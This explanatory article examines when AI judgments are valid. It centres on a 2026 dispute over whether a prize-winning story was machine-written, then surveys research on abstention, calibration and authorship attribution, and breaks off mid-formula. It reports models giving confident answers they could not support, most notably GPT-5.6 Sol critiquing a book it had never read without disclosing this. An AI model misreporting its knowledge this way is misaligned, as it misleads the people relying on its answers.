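# Asking AI Systems for Judgments They Cannot Validly Make

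## What makes an AI judgment valid or invalid

Besides facts, people ask AI systems for judgments, such as who wrote an anonymous letter, whether a machine wrote a story, how old the writer of a message is, or whether someone is lying. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, usually give a fluent answer that reads much the same whether or not the model had any way to find it out. Psychologists and forensic scientists call a judgment valid when it has evidence behind it. A 2026 dispute over a short story illustrates this well, partly because the public still does not know the right answer.

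### The Granta case

The London-based Commonwealth Foundation runs the Commonwealth Short Story Prize, a free competition for unpublished fiction. Independent judges choose the winners without seeing the writers' names. The prize drew 7,806 entries in 2026, according to the Foundation's *Commonwealth Short Story Prize* (2026), and in mid-May the Foundation announced five regional winners. The Caribbean winner was "The Serpent in the Grove" by the Trinidadian writer Jamir Nazir, about a poor farmer who plots to kill his wife. The British literary magazine Granta published the five stories on its website, as it had done with the winners since 2012, but its editors had no part in choosing them.

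On 18 May the writer Nabeel Qureshi posted that ChatGPT had generated Nazir's story, and pointed to its many "Not X, not Y, but Z" sentences. Another user ran the text through Pangram, a commercial program that classifies writing as human or machine-made. Pangram's *AI is writing prize-winning fiction* (2026) reports that the program classified the text as 100% AI-generated.

Granta's publisher, Sigrid Rausing, wrote in a public statement that the magazine had then shown the story to Claude, a general-purpose chatbot, and asked whether it was AI-generated. Claude's reply concluded that the story was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human". According to the reply's more cautious ending, two passages, a morning greeting and a paragraph about an acre of land, had a kind of specificity "that models still struggle to produce unprompted", so any human core was probably there. Rausing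 acknowledged that the AI critique might "itself reflect AI bias" and wrote that "perhaps we never will know" the truth. The case went viral after this statement, Gibbs and Coto (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *AI controversy swirls around writer from Trinidad and Tobago who won prize*.

On 19 May, the Foundation's director-general, Razmi Farook (2026), answered in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize* that all the shortlisted writers had personally denied using AI, and that until a reliable way to detect it emerged, the prize "must operate on the principle of trust". Three days later she promised a full review. On 22 June, Farook (2026) reported in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* that, for the review, the Foundation had interviewed all the regional winners about their creative process and examined working drafts, time-stamped documents and notes. It had run no AI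 tools on the stories. "We are satisfied that AI was not used to write the winning stories," she wrote. Nazir later won the overall prize.

Jamir Nazir denies using AI. He says he went through six or seven drafts, often working on his phone with speech-to-text software and refining each line before moving on (Repeating Islands, *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review*, 2026). Few of his accusers changed their minds. Chakrabarty, who researches the quirks of machine prose, called the story "completely AI-generated" in *AI-slop, GrantaGate and Bad Writing*, and a column in UnHerd (2026) made a similar claim days after the award. Granta had by then stopped publishing the prize's winners.

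### What each piece of evidence could establish

Claude, Pangram's detector and the readers who spotted "tells" all worked from the same published text. Literary Hub's *A prize-winning story published in Granta was (very likely) written by AI*, for instance, listed parallelism, repeated phrase endings and groups of three. Agreement among readers of one text is weaker evidence than agreement among independent witnesses. If Nazir's style happens to overlap with ChatGPT's, they could all be wrong for the same reason.

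The words still have some value as evidence. Pangram's engineers trained their detector on pairs of documents, one written by a person and one generated by a machine, with similar topic, length and style, so that it would learn what distinguishes them. Researchers have also measured how often it errs. A high score from such a program is evidence that a text resembles machine output. The score does not show how the text was produced, so a single 100% cannot distinguish a story that a model wrote from one that a person wrote and a model then polished. Claude's answer was weaker evidence, because Rausing cited no record of how often Claude gets this question right.

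Drafts and timestamps are evidence of how a story was written, so in principle they could outweigh any number of readings of the finished text. John Edward DeMicoli, the Maltese regional winner, whose story the detector had also flagged, argues this in WhosWho.mt's *Documentary evidence carries far greater weight*. How much weight such records deserve depends on what they contain. Weeks of small, messy revisions in a file's history are hard to fake, but a few dated drafts are much easier, since anyone can ask a chatbot for a rough version and retype it. Farook named the kinds of document the Foundation examined but did not describe their contents or estimate how often a review like hers would mistakenly clear a machine-written story, so outsiders have to trust that the Foundation's review was thorough.

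The remaining evidence is weaker. A denial is weak evidence because innocent and guilty writers both deny the charge. The overall award reflects the judges' view of the story's merit, not its origin. Critics also emphasized Nazir's author photograph, which he admitted involved AI. That may bear on his candour, but not on who wrote the story. Someone who has not seen the drafts has good reason to leave the question open and describe Claude's verdict as neither proven nor disproven.

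### Validity and the terms around it

Validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting an output as an answer to the question asked, for a stated use and population. It applies to a particular use of a method, so "Is Claude valid?" can't be answered without specifying the question, use, and population.

Rausing asked whether the story was AI-generated. Claude answered that a human had not produced it "unaided", Pangram's label was "fully AI-generated", and Farook found that the winners had not used AI to write their stories. These are different claims, and it is easy to lose track of the question asked. If a man dictates a story into his phone and runs a grammar checker over it, he has had help from software. Claude's answer could therefore be true of his story, even though Pangram's label would be false and most people would say that he wrote it.

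Whether an AI judgment is valid depends just as much on how it is used and whose work is being judged. An output that justifies a second look at a manuscript may be far too weak to justify calling its writer a fraud. A tool that performs well on student essays may do worse on literary fiction from Trinidad.

To measure validity, testers need ground truth, an independently established right answer to score each judgment against. The public has none for Nazir's story but does have it for older stories. Pangram ran the prize's whole archive of regional winners since 2012 and flagged one of the five from 2025 and three of the five from 2026. One of its researchers said that no earlier story appeared to be AI-written, the Indian news site Scroll reported. The winners from 2012 to 2022 came out before ChatGPT, so they serve as known human cases, and the absence of flags among them counts in the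 detector's favour. But the test was small. At five winners a year, there were about 55 such stories, and a detector that wrongly flagged 5% of human stories would still have roughly a one-in-seventeen chance of flagging none of them. Most validity evidence comes from tests of this kind, on cases with known answers.

A 2016 US government report on forensic science distinguished foundational validity from validity as applied. Foundational validity means that adequate studies have shown a method to be repeatable, reproducible and accurate at a known level. For a chatbot, repeatable would mean that the same story and prompt produce the same verdict again, and reproducible would mean that other people get that verdict when they word the question their own way. Validity as applied means that someone used a valid method reliably in the case at hand, and that the case resembles those in the tests.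 Granta's query to Claude fell short on foundational validity, since Rausing pointed to no studies. Pangram's detector has studies behind it, so the argument there is mostly about whether it has been tested on texts like the one in question, a polished, heavily figurative story that its author says he dictated line by line.

The false positive rate matters especially to a writer under suspicion. It is the share of truly negative cases that a method wrongly calls positive, here the share of human stories that it labels AI. The blog post *Stylometric Summer?* (anotherpanacea, 2026) compares two estimates for Pangram's detector: about 1 in 11,000 for creative writing by the company's own count, and 2 to 3% in an outside study. If humans had written all 7,806 entries to the prize, the detector would wrongly label fewer than one entry as AI on average at the lower rate, and between 156 and 234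 at the higher one. The probability that a particular accused writer is innocent also depends on how many entrants used AI, so neither rate alone gives that probability.

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the frequency of being right. Claude's "almost certainly" expressed confidence, and nobody can check its calibration from a single story. If Claude used the phrase for a hundred stories and 97 of them turned out to involve AI, readers could rely on the phrase, but not if only 60 did. Calibration alone doesn't make a judgment useful. On a pile of stories that is half human and half machine-made, a program that answers "50% likely" every time is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help readers tell which stories are which.

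### Lucky guesses, high confidence and good explanations

If Nazir confessed or released a screen recording of every draft, that would settle who wrote the story but not whether asking Claude is a sound way to find out. Even if Claude had answered correctly, a coin toss would have done the same half the time. Skill can be separated from luck only by testing Claude on a series of texts whose authorship is known. A coin would get ten out of ten only about once in a thousand attempts. The series has to include both human and machine texts, since a program that always answers "AI" will catch every machine-written story.

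High confidence is not a substitute for such a run. Pangram's report on the story divided it into twelve segments and marked each one as AI with high confidence. The twelve results are not independent, because the segments share an author and a style. A detector that wrongly marks one segment as AI because of its style will probably make the same mistake on the others.

A persuasive explanation is harder to resist, and anotherpanacea's tests on the story show how one can mislead. The blogger gave GPT-5 the first 500 words and asked it to write the next 150 in the same voice, without showing it Nazir's continuation. The two passages were strikingly similar. Each opened with a simile for the rum shop, contained the phrase "the air sweet with cane", and counted off the effects of one drink, two drinks, three. By vocabulary overlap, Nazir's text looked more machine-written than a control story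 GPT had written. But when anotherpanacea repeated the test at three other points in the story, the overlap dropped substantially, and the average over all four put Nazir between the machine control and a human one. That comparison was rough because the human control was a memoir essay, not fiction, and a variant of the test that gave the model more of the story pointed back towards machine generation. The blogger declined to give a verdict. The first result had come with a detailed, quotable account of why the story was machine-made, which was convincing even though it rested on a single 150-word passage.

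Sometimes the explanation has no connection with the verdict. According to anotherpanacea, the notes in a Pangram report come from a different model, which adds them after the detector has classified the text. The detector learned features that a human reader would not have names for.

### Four ways a judgment can fail

Judgments go wrong for quite different reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason.

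An AI judgment can be invalid because the input does not contain the answer. For example, a person or a chatbot could have written the email "Thanks, Tuesday works for me." The text would be identical either way, so no reader, including a better model, could tell from it who wrote it. A story of more than 3,000 words gives a detector more clues, but it still does not show whether the author got the plot from a chatbot and then wrote every sentence alone.

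A judgment can be invalid because the information it requires exists but the model has no access to it. Suppose a teacher pastes an essay into a new chat and asks the model whether it wrote the essay for a student last week. The company's servers may hold a log that would show whether it did, but the model has only the essay. Granta's query had the same defect, since Claude received the finished story and none of the drafts or notes that the Foundation later asked to see. The remedy is to get the records, and once a person has them there may be little left for the model to judge.

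In other cases, the text contains all the information the judgment needs, but nobody has shown that the AI can use it. Machine-written fiction of that length may well carry statistical traces of its origin, and Pangram's business depends on detecting them. That doesn't establish whether Claude can detect them when someone pastes in a story and asks whether a machine wrote it. Testing Claude on a few hundred stories of known origin would go a long way towards settling the question. This is the most hopeful kind of failure, because a test could show that the judgment is valid.

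In the last kind, the thing being judged has no agreed ground truth. Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026) reports the view of Jarrel de Matas, a health humanities scholar at the University of Texas Medical Branch, that spell-checking, outlining and research with AI are acceptable if writers disclose them, but that asking a model for ideas hands it some authority over the work. The Brooklyn Caribbean Literary Festival bars entrants from using language models in any way on their submissions, including to generate, edit, revise or summarise them. The same writer, working the same way, could be honest under de Matas's standard and a cheat under the festival's. A recording of every keystroke would not resolve the difference, but a rule would help. The Lagos Review's *Commonwealth Short Story Prize delayed until 2027 over AI concerns* (2026) reported that the Commonwealth Foundation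 has put off opening the 2027 prize until January while it reviews its entry rules and guidelines.

Even a rule can't settle some questions. Several critics said that Nazir's story won because prize juries like "formulaic" postcolonial fiction. Kejera (2026), a former shortlisted writer, reread every winner since 2012 to test this claim and concluded in *Write Me a Commonwealth Story* that the stories "could hardly be called formulaic". A chatbot would readily take a side, but there is no answer key to score its answer against.

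### Untested is not the same as refuted

None of this shows that Claude cannot recognise machine-written fiction. To show that a method is invalid, someone has to test it on known cases and find that it does no better than guessing, or too little better for the purpose. A method has not been shown to be valid if such testing is missing or inadequate. Claude might be rather good at this task, as newer models handle some judgments well that older ones got wrong. Nobody in the dispute produced the evidence needed to dismiss its verdict as worthless.

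Missing evidence is still enough reason not to rely on the verdict. How much a verdict should affect a decision depends on how often verdicts like it are wrong. Without that error rate, Rausing could not know whether "almost certainly" deserved more or less weight than an editor's hunch. Anyone who gives the verdict weight anyway is assuming an error rate, most likely based on how sensible the reply sounded. The accused writer is even worse off, because he could dispute a known error rate or ask whether it holds for writers like him, but he can do neither when there isn't one.

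One objection is that people constantly act on untested judgments, so if a missing error rate disqualifies Claude, it should disqualify them too. Editors reject manuscripts on instinct, at least seven people with no measured accuracy at anything read each winning story, and the Foundation has published no error rate for its review of drafts.

The complaint is partly right, and it does count against the Foundation's confidence in its finding. But how much support a judgment needs depends on what happens if it is wrong. A hunch is reason enough to ask a writer for his drafts, which takes him an afternoon, but not to accuse him publicly of plagiarism, which may end his career. Farook was about right to describe detectors as "useful indicators" that cannot give conclusive evidence on their own, although her review left them out. An untested answer from a chatbot can be a reason to investigate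 further, provided that somebody then does so.

Setting aside a detector's verdict does not show that the writer didn't use AI, either. In October 2026, accusers cited a Pangram result against the winner of the Caine Prize, an award for African fiction. A month later, Brittle Paper's *Caine Prize Confirms Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza as 2026 Winner* (2026) reported that the prize had confirmed the award after a review found "no evidence" of generative AI use. That is a weaker claim than Farook's statement that the winners had not used AI. How strongly it supports the winner depends on how likely the review was to find evidence of AI use if there had been any.

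## Why models answer and why users believe them

Claude could have told Granta that it had no tested way of determining whether a machine wrote the story. Chatbots can reply this way, and some of the newest often do. How often they do depends a good deal on what developers reward in training, and the usual rewards have long favoured guessing.

### How right-or-wrong grading rewards a guess

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the text in a huge collection of documents. In post-training, developers push it towards useful answers, partly by rewarding some outputs over others. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains how each stage contributes to "hallucinations", the field's word for plausible falsehoods.

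Pretraining leaves gaps because some facts follow no pattern. Nobody can work out one person's birthday from other people's, so a model has little basis for an answer if the date appeared in its training data once or never. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know" in such cases, but most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, favour guessing. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right, even one in 365, scores better on average than abstaining. If two models have the same knowledge, the one that always guesses will outscore the one that admits uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks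 and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

Some school exams deal with bluffing by deducting marks for wrong answers, and the researchers propose the same for models. The question would state a confidence threshold, t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1−t) points. The average score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying by (1 − t) shows that this is positive when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. Answering therefore raises the expected score only when the model's confidence exceeds the threshold.

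A wrong answer loses 1 point at t = 0.5 and 9 points at t = 0.9. The table gives the average score for answering at three levels of confidence. Abstaining always scores 0.

| Chance of being right | Right-or-wrong grading | t = 0.5 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | +0.50 | 0 | −4.0 |
| 80% | +0.80 | +0.60 | −1.0 |
| 95% | +0.95 | +0.90 | +0.5 |

The first row describes a model that cannot distinguish human stories from machine-made ones, on a test with equal numbers of each. On average, guessing earns it half a point per story under ordinary grading but loses it four points per story at t = 0.9.

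The algebra is simple and surely right, but whether it explains how chatbots behave is an empirical question. Few benchmarks include questions such as who wrote an anonymous letter, so the argument holds only if models that learn to guess on questions with an answer key also guess on questions without one.

### Tests of abstention

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that the habit does carry over. Researchers at Meta gave 20 models more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some questions had no known answer, and others rested on a false premise or left out something essential, like a request for a dog's drug dose that omits the dog's weight. Another model judged whether each reply abstained, and its judgments matched human labels on 88% of a sample. Performance ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions that nobody can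 answer to nearly zero on a medical set. Larger models did hardly better than small ones.

The researchers also tested Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released copies from successive stages of post-training. Training on example answers and on preferences between answers improved abstention for most kinds of question. The last stage, which rewarded verifiably correct output in mathematics and instruction-following, made abstention worse, as the incentive argument predicts.

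Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, showed the same effect more strongly. Two of them abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built from. They did worse even on mathematics problems from which the researchers had deleted necessary facts, and they often invented the missing facts. In some cases they expressed doubt in their working but still gave a definite final answer.

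Later tests found similar problems in newer models. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reasoning versions of open models such as Qwen3 and Olmo 3.1 still handle unanswerable questions worse than their ordinary versions. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested six models that take both images and text by giving them instructions for a robot. They abstained 41.3% of the time when the object in the instruction was missing from the picture, but only 2.6% of the time when the instruction could have meant several objects. More reasoning effort lowered abstention in the GPT-5.4 family.

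Counting how often a model abstains does not show whether it abstains on the right questions. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) tried to measure both in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*. They wrote 194 multiple-choice questions from Arctic research papers, each with the option "I abstain from answering", and made a second version of each by replacing the right answer with another wrong one. Eight models answered both versions three times. Removing the right answer raised the abstention rate by only about 5 percentage points on average.

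Abstention rates differed far more between models than between questions with the right answer present and questions with it removed. With the right answer present, GPT-5.6 Sol abstained 0.2% of the time, Claude Fable 5.1 36.1% and ChatGPT Astra 63.0%. With it removed, the rates rose to 2.1%, 46.9% and 74.1%, though the increase was statistically significant only for Fable and Astra.

Wilcox and colleagues count every abstention on a question that has a right option as a false one. That seems harsh, since a model that doesn't know the finding ought to decline. Judging by the published rates, Astra was right roughly nine times in ten when it did answer such a question, and Sol fewer than six times in ten. So Astra's caution seems at least partly selective, although it still picked an option about a quarter of the time when none was right. The questions are also a weak point, because models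 wrote and checked them and no Arctic expert reviewed a sample.

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) applied the t = 0.5 rule directly in a larger test, *AA-Omniscience*. They asked 36 models 6,000 difficult factual questions, told them to answer only if confident, and subtracted a point for each wrong answer. Only three models scored above zero. GPT-5 at high reasoning effort tied for the most right answers, at 39%, but it gave wrong answers to 81% of the questions it did not answer correctly.

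Models have since learned much more. On a harder set of questions introduced in October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Claude Fable 5.2 first, with 79% right and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so Fable 5.2 answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. Those wrong answers make up more than half of the questions it didn't get right, compared with 4% for Gemini 4 Carbon. A model can know a lot and still guess at much of what it doesn't know, and current models vary widely in how much they guess.

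### The Doctor Fry test

In these benchmarks an answer key shows when a model has guessed, but ordinary users seldom have one. In 2026 one user made sure he could check a model's answer by buying a second-hand copy of *Doctor Fry*, Derek Winterbottom's 1977 biography of an English headmaster. The publisher had printed 2,000 copies, and as far as he could find, nobody had digitised the book. After reading it, he told GPT-5.6 Sol that he had just finished the chapter on Fry's time teaching at Durham and asked what it thought of Winterbottom's description of Fry's cricketing abilities.

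Sol answered that the description was "slightly generous". It had found an online school register that listed Fry in the cricket team in 1869 and 1870, and it attributed Winterbottom's supposed exaggeration to admiration for his subject. According to the buyer, these comments had nothing to do with the chapter. The buyer repeated the question at reasoning levels from "Light" to "Extra High" and got similar answers. Sol did not disclose at any level that it had not read the book.

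One book and one question cannot show how often Sol or other models do this. The repeats at different reasoning levels used the same model and prompt, so their agreement adds little. The test included no comparison with a book that Sol could read. Outsiders also cannot check Sol's errors, because the buyer has kept the details private so that he can reuse the test.

Even without those details, the more serious fault is clear. Sol judged a text it did not have, and its reply gave the reader no sign of this. A single case is enough to show that a current model can do this in response to a natural, polite question. The case also fits Sol's almost complete failure to abstain in the Arctic test. Astra or Claude might have replied differently.

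The buyer then asked again, this time requesting epistemic humility and no unsubstantiated claims. Only the reply from Sol's "Low" setting disclosed that the model could not access the text. The other replies had much the same content as before but now described their conclusions as "cautious" or "tentative".

### Confidence inside the model and in its words

One explanation for Sol's reply is that nothing in the model distinguished a book it had read from one it hadn't. Another is that something in the model did distinguish them, but the model had been trained to answer anyway. Research on other models gives some support to the second explanation.

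A language model assigns a probability to each word it might produce next, and researchers can use these probabilities to measure its internal confidence. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) tests how well this measure separates right answers from wrong ones. Its score, AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Three models from 2022 to 2024 scored between 0.75 and 0.78, so their probabilities contained useful though imperfect information about their errors.

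*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but do not indicate this in their answers. Hedges such as "probably" are also unreliable signs of doubt. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) cites several studies in which hedges did not track the model's internal confidence.

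This may be why a request for humility often changes a response's tone but not its content. "Be humble" describes a way of writing, so a model can comply by putting "tentative" in front of a conclusion it has already reached. The request adds no information about the book and doesn't tell the model to check whether it has the text. More specific instructions seem to work better. Kirichenko and colleagues raised abstention with a prompt that described the situations in which a model should not answer.

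Even a general request for humility sometimes changes a model's behaviour. *Accurate but Not Humble* (2026) tested such an instruction on AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps. With it, GPT-5 flagged uncertainty 28 percentage points more often on a web-research test, but its accuracy fell by 6 points.

Asking a model how sure it is also gives mixed results. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025), a Carnegie Mellon University study, compared chatbots with people on several tasks. One task was to identify 20 rough sketches, as in Pictionary, and another was to answer 22 trivia questions that were hard to look up. Both the chatbots and the people predicted their scores beforehand and estimated them again afterwards, without being told how they had done.

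| Task and participant | Average right | Predicted before | Estimated after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches (20): people | 12.4 | 13.1 | 12.9 |
| Sketches: ChatGPT-4 | 12.5 | 13.2 | 16.1 |
| Sketches: Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.9 | 10.0 | 14.4 |
| Trivia (22): people | 11.5 | 11.2 | 9.7 |
| Trivia: ChatGPT-4o | 13.8 | 17.1 | 17.2 |
| Trivia: Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 16.2 | 14.1 | 15.1 |

Out of every twenty sketches, Gemini recognised fewer than one but afterwards estimated that it had recognised fourteen. People's estimates of their sketch scores improved slightly with experience, while both chatbots' estimates got worse. On trivia, however, Sonnet underestimated its score, and people's confidence in individual answers had no relation to whether the answers were right (an AUC of 0.50, against 0.65 for Sonnet). All these chatbots are at least a generation old, so the figures are weak evidence of how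 well a 2026 model would estimate its own score.

Asking a chatbot to check its answer may not help either. In the Psychonomic Society interview *The overconfidence of LLMs*, Oppenheimer describes telling a chatbot to double-check its information about submitting a paper. It replied that it had done so and was confident, but it was still wrong.

### Why the answers persuade

People usually judge how sure a speaker is by more than their words. Oppenheimer told Bittel in *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* that a furrowed brow or a slow answer reveals doubt, and that a chatbot offers fewer such cues. Steyvers and colleagues measured how well people can judge an answer from its text alone.

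In two experiments, 301 people saw questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. When they read the model's ordinary explanations, they overestimated its accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Their AUC for telling right answers from wrong was about 0.6, well below the 0.75 or more for the models' internal confidence. The explanations conveyed little of the information the models had about which answers were doubtful.

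In the second experiment, the researchers varied the wording and length of the explanations. People trusted answers less when the explanation began "I am not sure". They also trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than a bare answer. For GPT-3.5, the long versions had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. People's AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, so the extra words did not help them spot errors. Claude's reply to Granta, with its remarks on particular passages, was the kind of answer that gains trust this way.

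In the multiple-choice part, these readers chose the same answer as the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. Most had no expertise in the subjects, so their own judgment was no better a guide than the model's, and it would be unfair to call them gullible. An editor wondering who wrote a story is in much the same position.

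Steyvers and colleagues simulated honest statements of confidence by selecting the cases in which the model's wording happened to match its internal confidence. People's trust then followed the model's accuracy more closely, but their own answers got no better. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites a similar result for displayed confidence scores. A reader who learns that a verdict is 70% likely to be right still can't tell whether it is one of the 30% that are wrong. The reader can still use the number to recognize when a verdict is too weak to act on.

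Readers respond differently to evidence they can inspect than to argument. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared ways of helping people check AI answers against documents. People accepted fewer answers when shown the relevant passages than when given the document alone. They accepted more when shown an explanation written by a model, and missed errors as a result. But sources can also persuade people for poor reasons. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) found that citing sources raised trust more than other kinds of explanation on factual questions, and that trust did not always follow the quality of the answer.

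### Questions that presuppose an answer

Users also contribute to the problem by building assumptions into their questions. Asking "Who wrote this?" presupposes that the text identifies its writer, and the expected answer is a name. The buyer of *Doctor Fry* likewise asked what Sol made of a description, which presupposed that Sol had access to one. Models often answer as if such assumptions were true, where a person might object.

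*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) tested models on 1,000 real questions from an internet forum, half of which rested on a false assumption. The models answered both halves equally fluently. Their confidence in their answers barely distinguished the two halves, scoring 0.49 to 0.58 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Asking the models directly whether the question was sound raised the score to around 0.65 for most of them, but one did worse than chance. The models named in the results, such as Qwen2.5-7B, are small, so the largest current models may well do better.

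Listing suspects encourages a model even more to give an answer. Suppose a manager pastes in an anonymous complaint and asks which of four employees wrote it. If a fifth person wrote it, the question is like the second version of the Arctic test, usually without the option to abstain. It is better to ask first whether the text contains enough to identify anyone, and to include "none of these" and "cannot tell" among the answers. This removes the pressure to pick a name, but it does not make the model able to identify the writer.

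### The price of abstaining

A serious objection to all this is that a model that declines too readily is useless. At the launch of AA-Omniscience, a program that answered "I don't know" to all 6,000 questions would have scored zero and ranked fourth out of 36. Astra abstained on 63% of Arctic questions, which would frustrate a researcher who wanted even a doubtful lead. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns that too much abstention produces "a safe but unhelpful model". Beam's developers devoted about 3% of its reinforcement learning, the reward-based part of its training, to answering factual questions only when it knows the answer. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, says that these models usually respond that they don't know when they cannot answer correctly, while two of the three leading models it compared them with nearly always guessed.

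Kalai and colleagues reply that developers don't have to choose one level of caution for every purpose. If the question includes a confidence threshold, t, the same model can guess freely at t = 0 and decline to answer at t = 0.9 unless it is more than 90% confident. Without a threshold, a developer has to choose a single compromise between wrong answers and unanswered questions, which won't suit everyone.

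The formula also works in reverse: if a wrong answer does k times as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold t should be k/(k + 1). An editor deciding whether to ask a writer for drafts might think a wrong suspicion does about as much harm as a right one does good, which gives t = 0.5. If a false public accusation of fraud does 99 times as much harm as a correct one does good, t is 0.99. People will disagree about these numbers, but they can argue about them openly.

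A stated threshold protects people only if the model is well calibrated for the task. Developers can check calibration more easily for trivia, where they have the answers, than for anonymous letters.

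## Naming the author of a text

Researchers usually test whether a model can name the writer of an anonymous text by collecting texts from known writers and removing the names. In one test, open models from 2023 and 2024 credited hundreds of passages from classic novels to the wrong author. By November 2026, the best model could name the writers of more than half of 15,136 unpublished peer reviews. When a writer was unfamiliar to it, the model usually still gave a name, and that name was almost always wrong.

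### What gives a writer away

Forensic linguists assume that everyone has an idiolect, a personal set of language habits that stays fairly stable across texts. Most of these habits are unremarkable on their own. Mikros (2025), in *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics*, gives the example of Ted Kaczynski, the American terrorist known as the Unabomber. Twelve common expressions, including "at any rate", "clearly" and "presumably", linked his anonymous manifesto to his other writings because very few people use all twelve.

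Function words, such as "the", "of" and "but", are the classic clue to who wrote a text. They are common in writing on any subject, and writers choose them with so little thought that they are hard to disguise. A writer's syntax can also remain recognisable when they deliberately imitate someone else. Jamie Starbuck murdered his wife Debbie while they were travelling, then sent emails in her name for almost three years. He noticed that she often used semicolons and copied the habit. Linguists could still tell their writing apart because the two spouses used semicolons for different grammatical purposes, according to Zeng and Nini's *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026).

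Subject matter is another kind of clue, because it narrows down who would write about it. An anonymous reviewer who complains that a paper ignores three articles by the same professor may well be that professor. Such clues help identify an author, but they can distort a comparison of styles, since two strangers who both post about beekeeping will share a lot of vocabulary. Some researchers therefore mask the topic before comparing styles, by replacing nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with grammatical labels and leaving the function words and punctuation in place.

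### Attribution, verification and open-set naming

Authorship attribution means naming the person who wrote a text. Researchers often study it by giving the system a closed list of, say, ten candidates and telling it that one of them is the writer. Authorship verification means deciding whether a disputed text has the same author as known texts. In *GerAV*, Kiefer, Leiter and colleagues (2026) consider verification closer to real forensic work, because investigators often don't know who the candidates are.

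When someone pastes a text into a chatbot and asks "Who wrote this?", the question is open-set, meaning the right answer may not be among the candidates available to the system. The writer could be anybody, including someone who has never published anything.

Accuracy on these tasks has to be judged against different rates of chance success. A blind guess is right one time in ten when choosing from ten candidates, and half the time on a verification test with equal numbers of same-author and different-author pairs. In open-set naming, a blind guess is almost never right, so a model that succeeds even 20% of the time has real skill, though its other answers may name innocent people.

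### How verification methods compare texts

The oldest methods count features of the text. Burrows' Delta compares how two texts use the most common words. It measures how far each text's use of each word lies above or below the norm for a collection, then averages the differences between the two texts. A small average means they use common words similarly. N-gram tracing cuts both texts into short overlapping strings, for example nine characters long, and measures how many they share.

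Two texts can also be similar because many people write that way, so other methods add comparisons with other people's writing. The impostors method collects texts by other people that resemble the known author's writing. It then repeatedly picks a random set of features and checks whether the disputed text is closer to the known author's writing or to the impostors'. If the known author's writing is consistently among the closest matches, that is evidence that the same person wrote the disputed text. LambdaG builds one statistical model of the known author's grammar and others from a reference population, then compares how probable the disputed text is under each. The result is a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable a finding is under one hypothesis than under its rival.

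Newer methods use neural networks that turn each text into a long list of numbers. Training pushes texts by the same person close together and texts by different people apart. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, tested one on Amazon reviews of about 700 words by 2,144 people. The average distance was 0.197 between two reviews by the same person and 0.371 between two by different people. The best cut-off between "same" and "different" was 0.265. A same-author pair was closer together than a different-author pair about 96% of the time.

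With this cut-off, a pair 0.15 apart and a pair 0.26 apart both get the verdict "same author". A yes-or-no answer doesn't show that the evidence is much weaker for the second pair.

Accuracy also depends heavily on the texts. Kiefer and colleagues tested many methods of judging whether two German posts from Reddit and Twitter had the same author. They measured accuracy with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a method misses a same-author pair or wrongly reports one. The established methods scored about 0.78 on 25-word texts and almost 1 on 900-word texts. Scores averaged 0.06 lower when the two posts dealt with different topics. A model trained on English tweets scored 0.70 on German ones, while a model trained on German scored 0.82. GPT-5, asked directly whether two texts had the same author, scored 0.08 below a much smaller model that the researchers had trained for the task.

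Imitation is also a worry, although simple attempts have mostly failed so far. Zeng and Nini had GPT-4o rewrite emails, text messages and tweets in the style of particular people, and six verification methods rejected most of the results. Gupta and Ishihara tried six newer models, and Gemini 3 Pro came closest to the writers it imitated, but largely by copying their sentences and phrases.

### The c@1 score

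A verification system that says "I don't know" about a pair 0.26 apart deserves some credit for it. PAN, a long-running series of competitions in text analysis, gives that credit through a score called c@1. In PAN's *Authorship Verification 2014* (2014), entrants gave each problem a number between 0 and 1. Anything above 0.5 meant the same author, anything below meant different authors, and exactly 0.5 counted as unanswered. The score is

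c@1 = (1/n)(n_c + n_u·n_c/n)

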